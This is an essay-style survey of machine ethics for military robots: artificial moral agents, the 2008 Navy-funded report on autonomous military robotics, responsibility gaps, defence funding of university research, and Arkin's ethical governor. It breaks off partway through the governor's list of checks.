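# Military robots, artificial moral agents and the ethics of defence-funded robotics research

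## Artificial moral agents and how defence money reaches robotics laboratories

Armed forces use military robots to carry loads, search buildings, watch borders, dispose of bombs and, in some cases, shoot. Human operators steer many of them remotely. Others, called autonomous weapon systems, select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Since the 2000s, philosophers and computer scientists have asked whether such a machine could take moral considerations into account, and several teams have tried to build or specify one that can. Defence agencies paid for much of this work, and researchers have argued ever since about whether to accept the money.

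The field behind these attempts is machine ethics, which studies how to make machines' own decisions morally acceptable. It is separate from the ethics of the people who use machines. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018), a sceptical paper, traces the field's name to a 1987 magazine article by Mitchell Waldrop. An academic symposium on the subject in 2005 led to an edited volume in 2011.

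### What an artificial moral agent is

An artificial moral agent is a machine whose design lets moral considerations affect what it does. Colin Allen, a philosopher who helped bring the term into use, explained in an interview that the word "artificial" is meant as a warning. In *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen (2010) pointed out that artificial sweeteners are not sugars, and that an engineered moral agent will likewise differ from one that grew up. He also took seriously the complaint that calling a machine an agent helps people avoid responsibility for what their technology does.

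Suppose a robot stands guard at the edge of a military camp, close to a village. It has a camera, a heat sensor, a loudspeaker and a machine gun. At night a figure walks towards the fence and keeps walking after being ordered over the loudspeaker to stop. The robot must either shoot or hold its fire.

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, sorted machines into four kinds according to how ethics enters into them. The weakest is the ethical impact agent, which is any machine whose actions do good or harm, whether or not its makers intended it. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* gives the example of a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. A robot sentry that fires at anything warm that crosses a line is also an ethical impact agent. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety, built into its design. Examples are a cockpit alarm that warns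 pilots they are too close to the ground and a cash machine that limits withdrawals. The sentry becomes an implicit ethical agent if its engineers fit a stop that keeps the barrel from turning towards a nearby village, or add a delay between the warning and the first shot, even though nothing in the machine represents the reason for either feature.

An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. To do this, the sentry would need some representation of what a civilian is, what surrender looks like and how much danger the soldiers asleep behind it are in. It would have to combine these in a case no engineer had listed, such as a figure carrying a long tool that might be a rifle. In Moor's phrase, such a machine acts from ethics and not merely according to it. A full ethical agent, of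 which a normal adult human is the standard example, also has consciousness, free will and intentionality, the capacity to have states of mind that are about something. A human sentry can dread the decision beforehand and be held responsible for it afterwards at a court martial.

Moor advised the field to aim for explicit agents, because he thought full agents were too high a target and implicit ones too low. He gave the growing use of drones and "battle bots" near civilians as one reason why robot ethics was unavoidable. But Moor (2007) conceded in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may in some cases be only a matter of degree. If the sentry has enough lockouts (no fire at anyone below a certain height, none at anyone with raised hands), they start to look like a rulebook. An engineer could describe a machine that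 checks a list of prohibitions as either kind of agent, and an engineer who is applying for funds has a reason to choose the more impressive description.

Moor proposed judging how good such a machine is by comparing its decisions with those of people, or by asking it to justify them. He preferred the second method because people disagree about the right answers. He also distinguished whether a machine can decide well from whether it should be allowed to decide. A robot might choose a woman's dinner well, but she might still rightly prefer to choose it herself. By the same reasoning, an army could have good grounds to leave the decision to fire to a soldier even if a robot sentry passed every test. Moor thought the most serious objection was that computers lacked common sense and did best in well-defined domains. Machines have acquired a great deal of everyday knowledge since he wrote in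 2009, but assessing a person at a fence in the dark, who may be trying to deceive the sentry, is still far from a well-defined task.

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Allen and Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, used two measures, autonomy and sensitivity to the morally relevant features of a situation. Autonomy means how much the machine does without human oversight. A hammer has neither, in an example of Wallach's reported by the student magazine Yale Scientific, while a thermostat can at least sense the temperature and switch on a furnace.

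As a machine rises on both axes, it passes through stages that, Allen stressed, have no hard boundaries. With operational morality, the designers have already made the moral decisions, which suits a relatively closed environment where the machine has few options. If the sentry guards a strip of desert that nobody may enter, its designers can probably list what will come to the fence and decide each response in advance. Beside a village with a market road, they could not anticipate every case, so the sentry would need functional morality, which is some built-in capacity to detect the ethically relevant features of a scene and choose among its options accordingly. Humans have full moral agency, and Allen left open whether machines could ever reach it.

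The two axes show a danger that Moor's ranking hides, which is that a machine can gain autonomy without gaining moral sensitivity. This happens if an army lengthens the sentry's shift from an hour to a month and withdraws the operator without changing the software. Allen described roughly this situation in 2010, with machines working in more open environments and little research on their moral sensitivity. Conversely, a sentry that flags "possible child" on a guard's screen but has no control over the gun is morally sensitive but hardly autonomous. Wallach argued in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* that either engineers must build moral decision-making into autonomous machines, or society must stop extending what those machines do, including as weapons.

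van Wynsberghe and Robbins think this is a false choice. Being in a morally charged situation, they argue, is one thing, and having a moral role is another. Their example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and tells the operator when a caller's breathing and speech suggest a heart attack. Lives depend on it, yet the operator makes the decision and carries the responsibility. The sentry that only alerts a guard is in the same position. If they are right, nothing in the technology forces an army to hand the decision to the machine; somebody chooses to do it. The argument is strongest where a person has time to decide, as Corti's operator does. It is weaker against an incoming rocket.

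The word "agent" is also disputed. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 systems, objects that Moor never defines a moral agent and that it is doubtful whether an autopilot is an agent at all. It cites the philosopher Kenneth Himma, who holds that a moral agent must make free choices, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules correctly in the standard cases. Himma thinks this requires consciousness, which would rule out every existing robot. The survey uses the term "ethical machine" instead.

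St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018), three researchers at the US Army's laboratory, side with Himma in *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*, though not as an official Army position. They argue that a robot cares about nothing, so praise and punishment have no effect on it. Its identity is also uncertain. A robot accused of a bad act might truthfully reply that it is an exact copy of the culprit, or that its software is now a newer version. These are good reasons not to blame the sentry, but they leave open whether its design should let moral considerations affect when it fires, which is all the looser definition requires.

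### The rules a sentry would have to apply

Much of the content of the ethical rules for military robots comes from the laws of war, also called international humanitarian law. These are the treaties and customary rules that govern conduct in armed conflict. Nobody wrote them with software in mind, but unlike moral philosophy, they give engineers a text to start from.

Under the rule of distinction, attacks may be directed only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians. The sentry must therefore classify a figure as a fighter or a civilian, and clothing may not be enough to tell them apart. The right classification can also change in the seconds between the warning and the shot, because civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and fighters gain protection when they surrender.

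Suppose the figure is plainly a fighter, with a rocket launcher, and a family is asleep in the house behind him. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. The rule sets no ratio between the two. St Amant and colleagues, who take their wording from the US Defense Department's 2015 manual on the law of war, remark that the rule is "subject to much interpretation". Before firing, the sentry would have to estimate how many people the bullets might hit and how much stopping this one man is worth to the camp, and then compare the two without a common unit.

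Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when and how it may use force in a given operation. They can be stricter than the law but cannot permit what it forbids. The camp's commander might order two warnings and no shot unless the person shows a weapon, and might change the order next month. Such orders are easier to code than proportionality, unless they rely on a term like "hostile intent", which someone must define in terms of what a heat sensor can detect.

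The Army trains its soldiers to do more than check rules. Under the 2004 handbook that St Amant and colleagues summarise, a soldier tests each possible course of action against the rules, then its likely effects, then the circumstances, and finishes with a "gut check". Programmers have some idea of how to write the test against the rules, but the gut check has no obvious counterpart in software.

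St Amant and colleagues describe a case in which driverless trucks carry supplies from Kuwait into Iraq. Insurgents on the route tend to stop convoys and then ambush them, so the trucks are instructed to stop only in an emergency. A young man steps out between the trucks. He may be bait, or he may just be crossing the road, and a truck has a couple of seconds to brake or drive on. If a truck hits him, the researchers trace responsibility to the people who planned the operation, those who built the robot or verified its capabilities, and those who designed the procedures and training for working with it. Each is responsible for what they could foresee and could have done differently. For example, if the designers of a sentry robot know that its sensor confuses children with crouching adults and never tell the commander, they are responsible for a death that results. This method doesn't work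 when no one could reasonably have predicted what the machine would do. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, in which a machine has caused harm and no person can fairly be held responsible.

### From a defence budget to a laboratory

In the United States, several agencies fund research for the armed forces. The most relevant here are DARPA (the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency), which backs high-risk projects, and the Office of Naval Research, which funds research for the Navy. An agency usually starts by publishing a call for proposals, often called a "broad agency announcement", that describes a problem or lists topics. University and company teams reply with a short outline, then a full proposal and budget. A programme manager chooses among them with the help of reviewers.

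The money then arrives under one of several kinds of agreement. A grant supports a line of research that the agency mostly leaves to the researchers. A cooperative agreement is similar but gives the agency a substantial part in the work. Under a contract, the agency buys something for its own use, such as a prototype, data set or report, and it can set milestones and stop paying when the team misses them.

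Defence budgets also sort research by its distance from use. Category 6.1 is basic research, done without a specific application in mind. Category 6.2, applied research, looks for ways to meet a known military need. In 6.3, advanced technology development, teams build components and prototypes and test them in realistic conditions. Higher numbers cover the engineering and testing of systems that the forces intend to field. A study of how people recognise surrender from posture could be 6.1. Software that detects raised hands in footage from a robot sentry would be 6.2, and a trial of the sentry on a firing range with soldiers around it would be 6.3. The categories don't show why a defence agency wanted the work done, so researchers have since looked for evidence of that in the wording of grant calls.

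The Defense Department has long been the largest funder of research and development in the US government, but most of its money goes to the later categories of that work, where universities do little. On campus, its funding matters most in engineering and computing. *Inside UC Irvine's growing ties to defense-funded research*, a 2026 review of records by New University, the student newspaper at the University of California, Irvine, counted just under $65 million in 79 defence grants related to engineering since 2016 and just over $20 million in 16 related to computer science. The grants averaged roughly $800,000 and $1.3 million respectively. Without each field's total funding, these figures do not show how much either depends on the military. The university's research office told the paper that it had about 1,060 agreements of all kinds in its defence category, including subcontracts, and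 124 projects with direct defence funding. Agreements and projects are different units, but the gap between the two counts suggests that a good deal of defence money reaches the campus through other institutions.

One Irvine project shows how quickly dual-use research can move between civilian and military use. TIPPERS, which the university's computing school developed in 2017, uses signals in a building to work out where people are and how full each floor is, with safeguards for their privacy. DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory funded it with $5.2 million. In 2019 the team demonstrated the system on a US Navy destroyer, and the school wrote of its potential to monitor soldiers and "enhance military operations", as New University reported.

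Machine ethics research also receives defence funding. According to Allen, by 2010 the US Army and Navy had both funded projects on ethical behaviour in robots. He believed that many officers had real moral concerns, though he acknowledged that a cynic could see the projects as cover for more impersonal killing. A Swiss defence procurement body paid for part of the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues.

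Researchers disagree about how far these questions concern them. Payam Heydari, who leads Irvine's part in a defence-led microelectronics hub that brings the university nearly $27 million, told the newspaper New University that the country has "no choice" but to advance its weapons. An anonymous student activist complained to the same paper that professors seldom discuss ethics.

The cases below bear on two questions. One is whether war is really where machines first need to make moral decisions, a claim made in a 2008 report for the US Navy and by many writers since. The other is whether researchers who take defence money must ask what their work is for, or may leave that question to the funding agency.

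## The 2008 Navy report and the case for war as the first setting

In December 2008, two philosophers and a roboticist at California Polytechnic State University delivered a study of about a hundred pages to the Office of Naval Research, which had paid for it. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) surveyed existing military robots, asked how engineers might program morality into later ones, and examined the legal and social problems that could follow. They took their standard from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist then working on the same problem for the US Army, who held that a robot need not always decide rightly, so long as it breaks the laws of war less often than soldiers do. They thought this a low bar. In a 2006 Army survey of US troops in Iraq, about 10% admitted mistreating a non-combatant unnecessarily, and fewer than half would have reported a comrade for unethical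 behaviour.

The authors never state in one sentence that war is the first setting in which machines will need moral judgement. They come close in the preface, where they expect advanced robots to reach the battlefield and "eventually" society. They come close again when they explain why they concentrate on weapons, which raise questions of life and death at once and so need attention before robots in factories or hospitals. The rest of the argument lies scattered through the report. Put in order, it runs like this:

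1. Armed forces want robots badly enough to keep pushing for more autonomy.
2. These robots carry weapons, so their errors kill people.
3. Poor communications and the speed of combat will make it impractical for a human to approve every decision.
4. A machine that must choose for itself, in situations its designers could not foresee, needs some capacity to assess moral considerations.
5. In war, the rules such a machine would have to follow already exist in writing.
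6. Governments are already paying for the work.

So machines will need moral decision-making in war before they need it elsewhere, and engineers have a better chance of supplying it there.

Most of these premises come from Lin and colleagues' own survey of military robotics. The one about unforeseen situations comes from Wallach and Allen, whose *Moral Machines* was then new. The Navy report credits them in a footnote with much of its chapter on programming. The remark about written rules appears in the same chapter and may also draw on their work. The emphasis on war comes from the Navy report, as *Moral Machines* covers machines in general, including software that approves financial transactions and systems that drive trains.

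### How well the premises hold up

The US military certainly wanted robots. According to *Military Robots and the Laws of War* (Singer, 2009), US forces invaded Iraq with no robots on the ground, but had 150 there by the end of 2004 and about 12,000 by the end of 2008. In 2000, Congress had required a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. In 2008 the Pentagon signed a $286 million contract for up to 3,000 PackBots, the small tracked robots that bomb-disposal teams send ahead of them. But soldiers usually steer a PackBot by remote control, and even with SWORDS, a tracked robot armed with a machine gun, a soldier did the firing from a distance. An army could therefore use thousands of such machines without any of them making a moral decision.

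John Canning, of the US Naval Surface Warfare Center, and Dabringer (2010), in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, explain why buying more robots leads to giving them more autonomy. People are typically the largest expense over a system's lifetime, so a force that buys many robots will want each operator to run several. An operator watching eight screens can't give much thought to any one shot. This is a better argument for growing autonomy than the sales figures, though military demand for robots has faded before. The US Army planned to spend $560 million on 780 small reconnaissance drones called Aquila. By 1987 it had spent more than $1 billion on a few prototypes, and it gave up. Singer blames policy decisions more than the technology.

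In October 2007, a semi-autonomous cannon belonging to the South African army malfunctioned, killing nine of the army's own soldiers and wounding 14 others. Lin and colleagues describe a "first-generation problem", in which nobody can know exactly what mistakes a new kind of robot will make until it has made some. A software company can release a program and patch its faults later, but an army that does this with a robot learns about the faults when they kill someone.

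The first argument for taking the human out of the decision is that radio works badly under water, so a robot submarine may be unable to contact an operator. In the air, there is a lag between an operator in Nevada pulling the trigger and the weapon firing, and some aircraft move too fast for human deliberation. Lin and colleagues count it among the few near-certainties that keeping a person in the loop will soon "seriously degrade battle efficiency". Their example of a weapon that already works alone is Phalanx, a gun on US Navy ships that finds incoming missiles by radar, assesses the threat, fires, and checks whether it has hit.

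Written rules make a military robot less easy to program than they seem to, as Lin and colleagues recognised. The rules do spare engineers the dispute over whose morality to program, since an American military robot would follow the American military's code whatever philosophers conclude about relativism. They also suit machines with narrow jobs, such as patrolling a border. But Lin and colleagues say only that codified rules make programming easier "in theory", and they later ask whether a robot may kill one high-ranking fighter if five civilians die with him, or if the attack does $10 million of unnecessary damage. To decide such cases, a program may need a specific ratio, which the rule of proportionality doesn't give.

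By Singer's figures, the US defence budget grew by 74% between 2002 and 2008, and spending on unmanned systems grew with it. Much of that spending went on vehicles. Lin and colleagues noted with some surprise that the Pentagon's 2007 plan for unmanned systems up to 2032 did not contain the word "ethics". Some money did reach machine ethics, including their own awards, but the premise about funding is much better supported for weapons than for moral software.

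### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs

Wallach and Allen sorted the ways of building an artificial moral agent by where its standards come from, and Lin and colleagues adopted their scheme.

In a top-down design, engineers start from an ethical theory or code, work out what a computer would have to know and calculate to apply it, and write software that does so. Built this way, the robot sentry at the camp fence might follow a list of duties and prohibitions, or it might estimate the results of shooting and of waiting and choose the action with the better expected result.

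Lin and colleagues illustrate the problems with lists of rules using the novelist Isaac Asimov's fictional robots. In order of priority, these robots must never harm a human or let one come to harm, must obey orders, and must protect themselves. A criminal could get around a ban on knowingly doing harm by dividing the job among several robots. One places the dynamite, another attaches the cord, and a third lights it, without any of them knowing that it is helping to kill someone. A robot must also recognise when a rule applies, and a surgeon bending over a wounded soldier with a knife looks much like an attacker. In any case, an army that wants its robots to shoot some people cannot use Asimov's ban on harming humans.

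Utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, has other problems. A utilitarian sentry would have to forecast how each option would affect everyone concerned, and might still be calculating when the figure reached the fence. Its calculations might also support acts that most people find monstrous, such as executing an innocent person to prevent a riot.

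Bottom-up designs do not rely on a theory of this kind. Engineers let the machine try things out in an environment and reward it for behaving well. They may also breed new generations of programs from the best performers of the last, or train a network on examples. Lin and colleagues trace the idea to Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion that researchers build a child's mind and educate it. They object that the breeding method requires somebody to first define "most moral" in terms a computer can measure. Bottom-up systems also work best with one clear goal, whereas a sentry has to protect the camp and spare the villagers. A trained network's output does not include reasons, which is a problem if an officer wants to know why it fired. The network also has no general rule to apply in a situation unlike anything in its training.

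Lin and colleagues therefore favour a hybrid approach modelled on virtue ethics, in which an agent's character matters more than the rules it follows. Aristotle thought people acquire virtues through practice, much as a neural network learns from examples. A list of virtues could serve as the top-down standard for judging what the machine has learned.

Virtues also depend on roles. In an example the authors borrow, good eyesight is a virtue in a rifleman but hardly matters in an accountant. This is why they think the approach fits soldiers. Other writers had proposed making intelligent machines basically altruistic and letting them learn the details, but a military robot can't be altruistic towards everyone. It has to be fierce to enemies and kind to comrades, and to tell them apart in circumstances its programmers never imagined. The authors add that the armed forces already value character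 in their personnel, and that officers could rely on a robot with stable dispositions.

Virtue is an attractive model, but it plays a smaller part in the proposal than this suggests. Lin and colleagues admit that a virtuous robot is a long way off. Until then, they would program the robot with the laws of war and each mission's rules of engagement as a proxy for morality. It could learn better ways to carry out its task but could never overwrite those rules. Building such a machine would not require virtue ethics. The robot would also face a problem that Lin and colleagues themselves raise about rules, which is that people may need good judgement to apply them correctly. Suppose a trained network estimates an 80% chance that a figure at the fence is armed, and a fixed rule forbids firing on civilians. The rule is sound, but applying it correctly depends on the network's estimate and on how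 much doubt someone has programmed the robot to tolerate.

### Does a weapon need morals or only safe engineering?

Critics have challenged the premise that came from Wallach and Allen. The computer ethicists Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller argued in 2008 that computer systems remain tied to the people who design and use them, and that it is dangerous to think of the systems as moral agents in their own right. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins add that much of what people call machine ethics is really safety. On this view, an armed robot needs good sensors, a narrow task and a person in charge, but it doesn't need ethics, just as a lift door doesn't need ethics to reopen when someone's arm is in the way.

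Several examples in the Navy report support the critics. Phalanx does no moral reasoning, and it needs little when firing at a missile over open sea. Samsung developed South Korea's SGR-A1, an armed sentry robot, for a zone on the border with the North where the army presumes that anyone who enters is an enemy, so its designers did not have to make it distinguish friend from foe. The remedies that Lin and colleagues suggest for poor target recognition are also choices about engineering and deployment, and none requires the robot to weigh one moral consideration against another. Armies could confine lethal robots to areas of heavy fighting that civilians have presumably fled, let them attack only weapons and other machines, or start with non-lethal robots.

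The opposing argument is that such precautions will sometimes fail. A child may stray into the zone, or a robot that attacks only weapons may mistake an ice-cream cone for a gun, an example that Lin and colleagues credit to Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield. They also imagine a commander who orders a robot to attack a house full of insurgents. The robot can sense through walls and detects many children inside. If "safe" means only that a machine obeys its operator without malfunctioning, a safe robot would attack the house. Lin and colleagues therefore prefer systems with even limited moral abilities to what they call "ethically blind" ones.

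Johnson and Miller's side could reply that the robot should report the children and wait. That is the better solution whenever there is someone to report to, so a lot depends on how often there isn't. Here speed and communications need separate treatment. Speed rules out human approval most clearly against incoming missiles, where the moral question is usually simple enough to settle in advance. (It is less simple for the land version of Phalanx in Iraq, because debris can fall on civilians.)

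Lost contact is a harder case. Lin and colleagues imagine a robot submarine that finds a ship presumed to be carrying both enemy weapons and civilian passengers. The submarine can't count people through an iron hull, and it may have no radio link. It could still surface to ask, as many underwater robots already do at intervals to exchange messages, or its owners could tell it to leave doubtful ships alone. Moral reasoning inside the weapon is then needed only in machines that are out of contact and among civilians, and whose owners are unwilling to let them hold fire. Such machines may well exist one day, but the premises make the class sound much larger.

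Part of the disagreement is about words. A robot sentry that holds its fire because it has detected a child is an artificial moral agent by the loose definition, since its design lets a moral consideration affect what it does. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could call the same feature a safety device. The practical dispute is over whether the feature also entitles the army to run the sentry without a human operator.

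### Did cars and care robots have an equal claim?

Driverless cars satisfy nearly all the same premises. In 2007, cars in a competition backed by DARPA drove themselves through a mock town, among other vehicles, while obeying traffic laws. Those laws are usually more exact than the rule of proportionality. A car's errors can kill, it often has no time to consult a passenger, and the research had public funding, in this case from a defence agency. Lin and colleagues noted that several cities already ran driverless trains, and that these raised in practice a famous philosophical puzzle about whether a train about to kill five people should divert to a track where it will kill one.

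There is a different case for starting with robots that look after old people. Their mistakes are less often fatal, but nobody has codified what to do when a widow refuses her pills, and a machine that spends all day in her home will often face such questions. Lin and colleagues mention that robots were already helping with elderly care, and ask whether people were "pawning off" an obligation on them. Care probably comes before war if the need for moral sensitivity depends on how many moral situations a machine encounters, but war comes first if it depends on how terrible one mistake can be.

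The best reply in favour of war as the first setting is that weapons are meant to do harm. A car's designers want it to hurt nobody, and in most emergencies it can simply brake. Only the designers of an autonomous weapon have to specify whom it should kill. Lin and colleagues also expect military inventions to spread into civilian life, as the Pentagon's ARPANET grew into the internet. Singer gives the example of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which evolved from a robot that its makers designed in 1997 to clear unexploded bomblets from Air Force runways. But he also reports that the military has borrowed civilian ideas, since the designers of drone controls copied video games.

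These replies support the claim that war is the most urgent setting, but they do much less to show that it would be the earliest. Lin and colleagues concede that autonomous armed robots "may be years away". Whether the prediction came true depends on what armies later deployed.

### Who answers for what the machine does?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in 2004, with learning machines in mind. If a machine keeps changing its behaviour through experience, its makers can no longer foresee or control what it will do, and blaming them begins to look unfair.

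Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, applied the problem to weapons in 2007. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who have surrendered. The programmer didn't tell it to, the officer who sent it out gave a lawful order, and punishing the robot would be pointless. Sparrow concluded that if nobody can fairly be held responsible for a weapon's crimes, using the weapon is wrong.

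Lin and colleagues first suggest that if parents may raise a child from infancy to be a soldier, and the army may accept the grown child as a volunteer, then it may also be acceptable to train a robot for the job. They acknowledge that the child, however, grows up able to refuse. Their main answer is to give robots what they call a "slave morality", which lets a robot choose the means to its goals but never the goals. The robot is therefore a tool, and people are responsible for the tools they choose. If it commits a crime, the commanding officer is to blame, unless a programmer or manufacturer introduced a fault that the officer didn't know about. War criminals who said they were following orders had no such excuse, because they could have disobeyed. Lin and colleagues think learning makes no difference so long as the machine can't rewrite its own basic rules.

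Much of this misses Sparrow's point. He agreed that the robot is not to blame, but doubted that it is fair to blame the officer. Lin and colleagues strengthen that doubt when they argue elsewhere that nobody can predict with certainty what a very large program will do, and that engineers use learning because they can't foresee every situation. They also admit, in their list of unsolved legal problems, that simply declaring the commander responsible "may oversimplify matters".

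They have a better answer in their proposals for testing. They want armies to put robots through long, realistic trials, with no people present at first, until the robots' mistakes are no worse on average than a typical soldier's. An officer who has read the results can foresee roughly how often the robot will go wrong, though not a particular death, and accepts that risk by sending it out, much as the owner of a guard dog does. The law can also divide responsibility, so a court might assign 10% of it to one party and 90% to another.

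This partly answers Matthias's worry, provided the tests are realistic. Lin and colleagues warn that they may not be, because a battlefield is messier than a test range and errors can go unnoticed in millions of lines of code. Testing does less to answer Sparrow's objection. A court can order compensation for a dead prisoner's family, but after a massacre by soldiers, somebody normally also deserves a murderer's punishment. An officer who deployed a well-tested robot in good faith has not done what a murderer does and doesn't deserve that punishment.

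Moral software may even make it harder to assign responsibility. If a robot refuses to attack a house because there are children inside, and insurgents in the house later kill a patrol, Lin and colleagues don't know who should answer for those deaths.

### The Navy as sponsor

The Navy was developing robots for use in the air, on land, and on and under the sea when it paid for this work. Lin and colleagues thought it "particularly fitting" that the Navy should support one of the first dedicated studies of the ethics. Their stated aim was to guide research on autonomous military robots without hindering it. They also hoped to prevent a public backlash like the one that had slowed genetically modified food.

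That purpose shows in how they treat objections to building the machines at all. Peter Asaro, a philosopher they had consulted, worried that robots would make wars easier to start, since fewer of a country's own soldiers would die. They reply that, by the same reasoning, armies should stop improving battlefield medicine. This dismisses a serious worry too quickly, because a government with better medicine must still risk its soldiers, while one with a robot army might not have to. They reject a pause in research because they think most of the dangers are not imminent enough to justify one. They also expect that once robots can match soldiers' conduct, there will be "little moral justification to keep them sidelined".

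Still, it would be unfair to call the report an advertisement. It thanks Sparrow and Sharkey for discussions, describes embarrassing malfunctions, and says it may be immoral to deploy robots that fail their tests. It also leaves open whether law and morality permit autonomous weapons at all. There is no sign that the Navy asked for particular answers, but a sponsor may not need to if the researchers it funds already share its question, which here was mostly how to introduce the machines responsibly. The Navy also funded *Robots in War* (Lin, Bekey and Abney 2009), which made much the same case, and by then Lin listed the US Naval Academy as an additional affiliation. But defence money can also pay for opposition. Austria's defence ministry published the collection that Dabringer edited, which includes interviews with Sparrow, Sharkey and Asaro.

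Lin and colleagues discuss a worry, which they attribute to Sharkey, that defence organisations could point to ethicists like them working on a problem and carry on without fixing it. They answer that the benefits of taking ethics seriously are obvious, that outsiders can judge an organisation's commitment by how much it spends on such research, and that it would be "readily apparent" if the organisation ignored the experts' advice. They add that by then it could be too late for the people harmed.

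Spending is a poor measure, because an ethics study costs little compared with a weapons programme and would be cheap cover for one. The report's conclusions also weaken the claim that people would notice if advice were ignored, because its authors say there that much of the work on military robots is probably secret.

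## The ethical governor built for the US Army

The Navy report's standard for military robots came from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. When the report appeared, Arkin had been trying for two years to build software that could meet that standard. He had proposed to the Army Research Office, which funds outside science for the US Army, that his team survey opinion on lethal robots, design software to restrain them, and then build and test a prototype. Arkin told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the idea had been "a hard sell". The office awarded him $300,000 over three years, according to the magazine.

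The Army paid for this work as basic research. The budget number on the final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), begins with 61, the code for basic research (category 6.1). Yet the work was meant for a definite use. One of its two objectives was to put an ethical code into a robot's controller so that the robot would obey the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The other was to gauge opinion on lethal robots so that the military could "judiciously determine" how best to use them.

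### Why a robot might behave better than a soldier

Arkin hypothesised that robots "can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can", as he told the New York Times in 2008. Routledge now quotes the line on its page for *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, his 2009 book about the project.

His evidence of how humans currently behave came from the US Army's 2006 mental health survey of troops in Iraq, which was also the source of Lin and colleagues' figures on mistreating non-combatants and reporting comrades. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Seventeen per cent agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Well over a third would have allowed torture to save a comrade or to get important information. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to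 mistreat civilians as those with low levels.

These figures make it plausible that there is room for improvement, but the survey does not give a rate of unlawful killing, which is what a robot would have to improve on. Most of the figures concern attitudes, and the rest are based on what troops admitted about themselves.

Arkin gave several reasons why a robot might behave more ethically than a human soldier. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when in doubt, even at the risk of being destroyed. It feels no anger or fear. People under stress tend to fit what they see to what they already expect, and Arkin thought software could avoid this. He also expected robots to have "more information available to them than any human soldier could possibly process". The quotation comes from a newspaper article that the blog Moral Machines reposted in 2009 as *Guilty Robots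 Make It into NYT*. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report any abuses it observed, and soldiers who knew this might behave better.

The point about self-protection is persuasive, but it supports unmanned weapons in general more than autonomous ones. A soldier who steers an armed robot from a safe distance is also out of danger and can wait before firing. A robot can report abuses without being armed. The arguments about emotion and information do favour autonomy, but they depend on the software interpreting its sensor data correctly.

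### What people told the project's survey

Lilia Moshkina, a graduate student in Arkin's laboratory, ran the opinion survey online with him in 2007. In *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, Moshkina and Arkin (2008) say they found respondents through robotics conferences, internet newsgroups and articles in magazines such as The Economist. They also wrote directly to 268 state legislators in Georgia and Oregon, 13 of whom replied. In total, 517 people responded, and 430 gave answers complete enough to use. Of these, 234 had experience in robotics research, 127 in the military and 69 in policymaking, with some people in more than one group. The remaining 116 were counted as the general public.

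Most questions compared a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control, and an autonomous robot that made its own decisions, including whether to kill. Acceptance fell as control moved from the human to the machine. Arkin reported that 56% of respondents thought it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life. Roboticists rated whether they would accept each of the three in roles such as guarding a perimeter or direct combat, on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). Their ratings averaged 1.8 for the soldier, 2.1 for the controlled robot and 2.8 for the autonomous one. They found reconnaissance the most acceptable role and crowd control the least.

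Two-thirds of all respondents wanted a robot to meet higher ethical standards than a soldier, and 59% thought an autonomous robot should be able to refuse an order it found unethical. Arkin's design fits both wishes fairly well, but it doesn't address Asaro's worry, shared by 69% of respondents, that wars would become easier to start. If they are right, robots that behave better than soldiers in every battle could still do more harm overall, because there would be more battles.

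These percentages don't represent the public at large, because the respondents were volunteers, more than half were roboticists, and only 11% were women. Among those who gave up partway, 43% stopped at the first questions about which roles soldiers and robots should have. Moshkina and Arkin attribute this to discomfort with the subject. If they are right, the results probably understate the opposition.

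### How the governor decides

The central piece of software is the ethical governor, which checks the lethal actions that the robot's controller proposes and blocks any that break the rules. Arkin named it after the device that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep their speed within safe limits. The software sits between the controller and the weapons, so engineers could in principle add it to a robot whose controller contains no ethical rules.

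Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe its job in the language of sets. Let P be the set of all responses the robot could make, and let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the one its controller proposes. Some of the responses in P are lethal. These divide into an ethical set, `P_l-ethical`, and an unethical set, `P_l-unethical`. The governor has to guarantee that, for every response that reaches the weapons,

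`ρ ∉ P_l-unethical`

which means that ρ is not a member of the unethical set. If the controller proposes a response that is, the governor replaces it with an acceptable alternative or with the null response, ø, in which the robot doesn't fire. It also tells the operator which rule the proposed attack would have broken.

Nobody could list every unethical response in advance, so the governor checks ρ against a set of constraints, C. Prohibitions, `C_Forbidden`, come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Obligations, `C_Obligate`, come only from the rules of engagement. Each constraint has a plain-English description, its origin, a switch that turns it on or off, and a logical formula. For example, the formula for the ban on attacking cultural property is `TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark`. If the robot has identified a target and the target is close to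 a landmark, the formula is true and the robot may not fire. Two people must give permission to change a constraint that comes from the laws of war.

The governor then goes through its checks in a fixed order:

1. Someone must have authorised lethal force, there must be a military need for it, and a person must have accepted responsibility.
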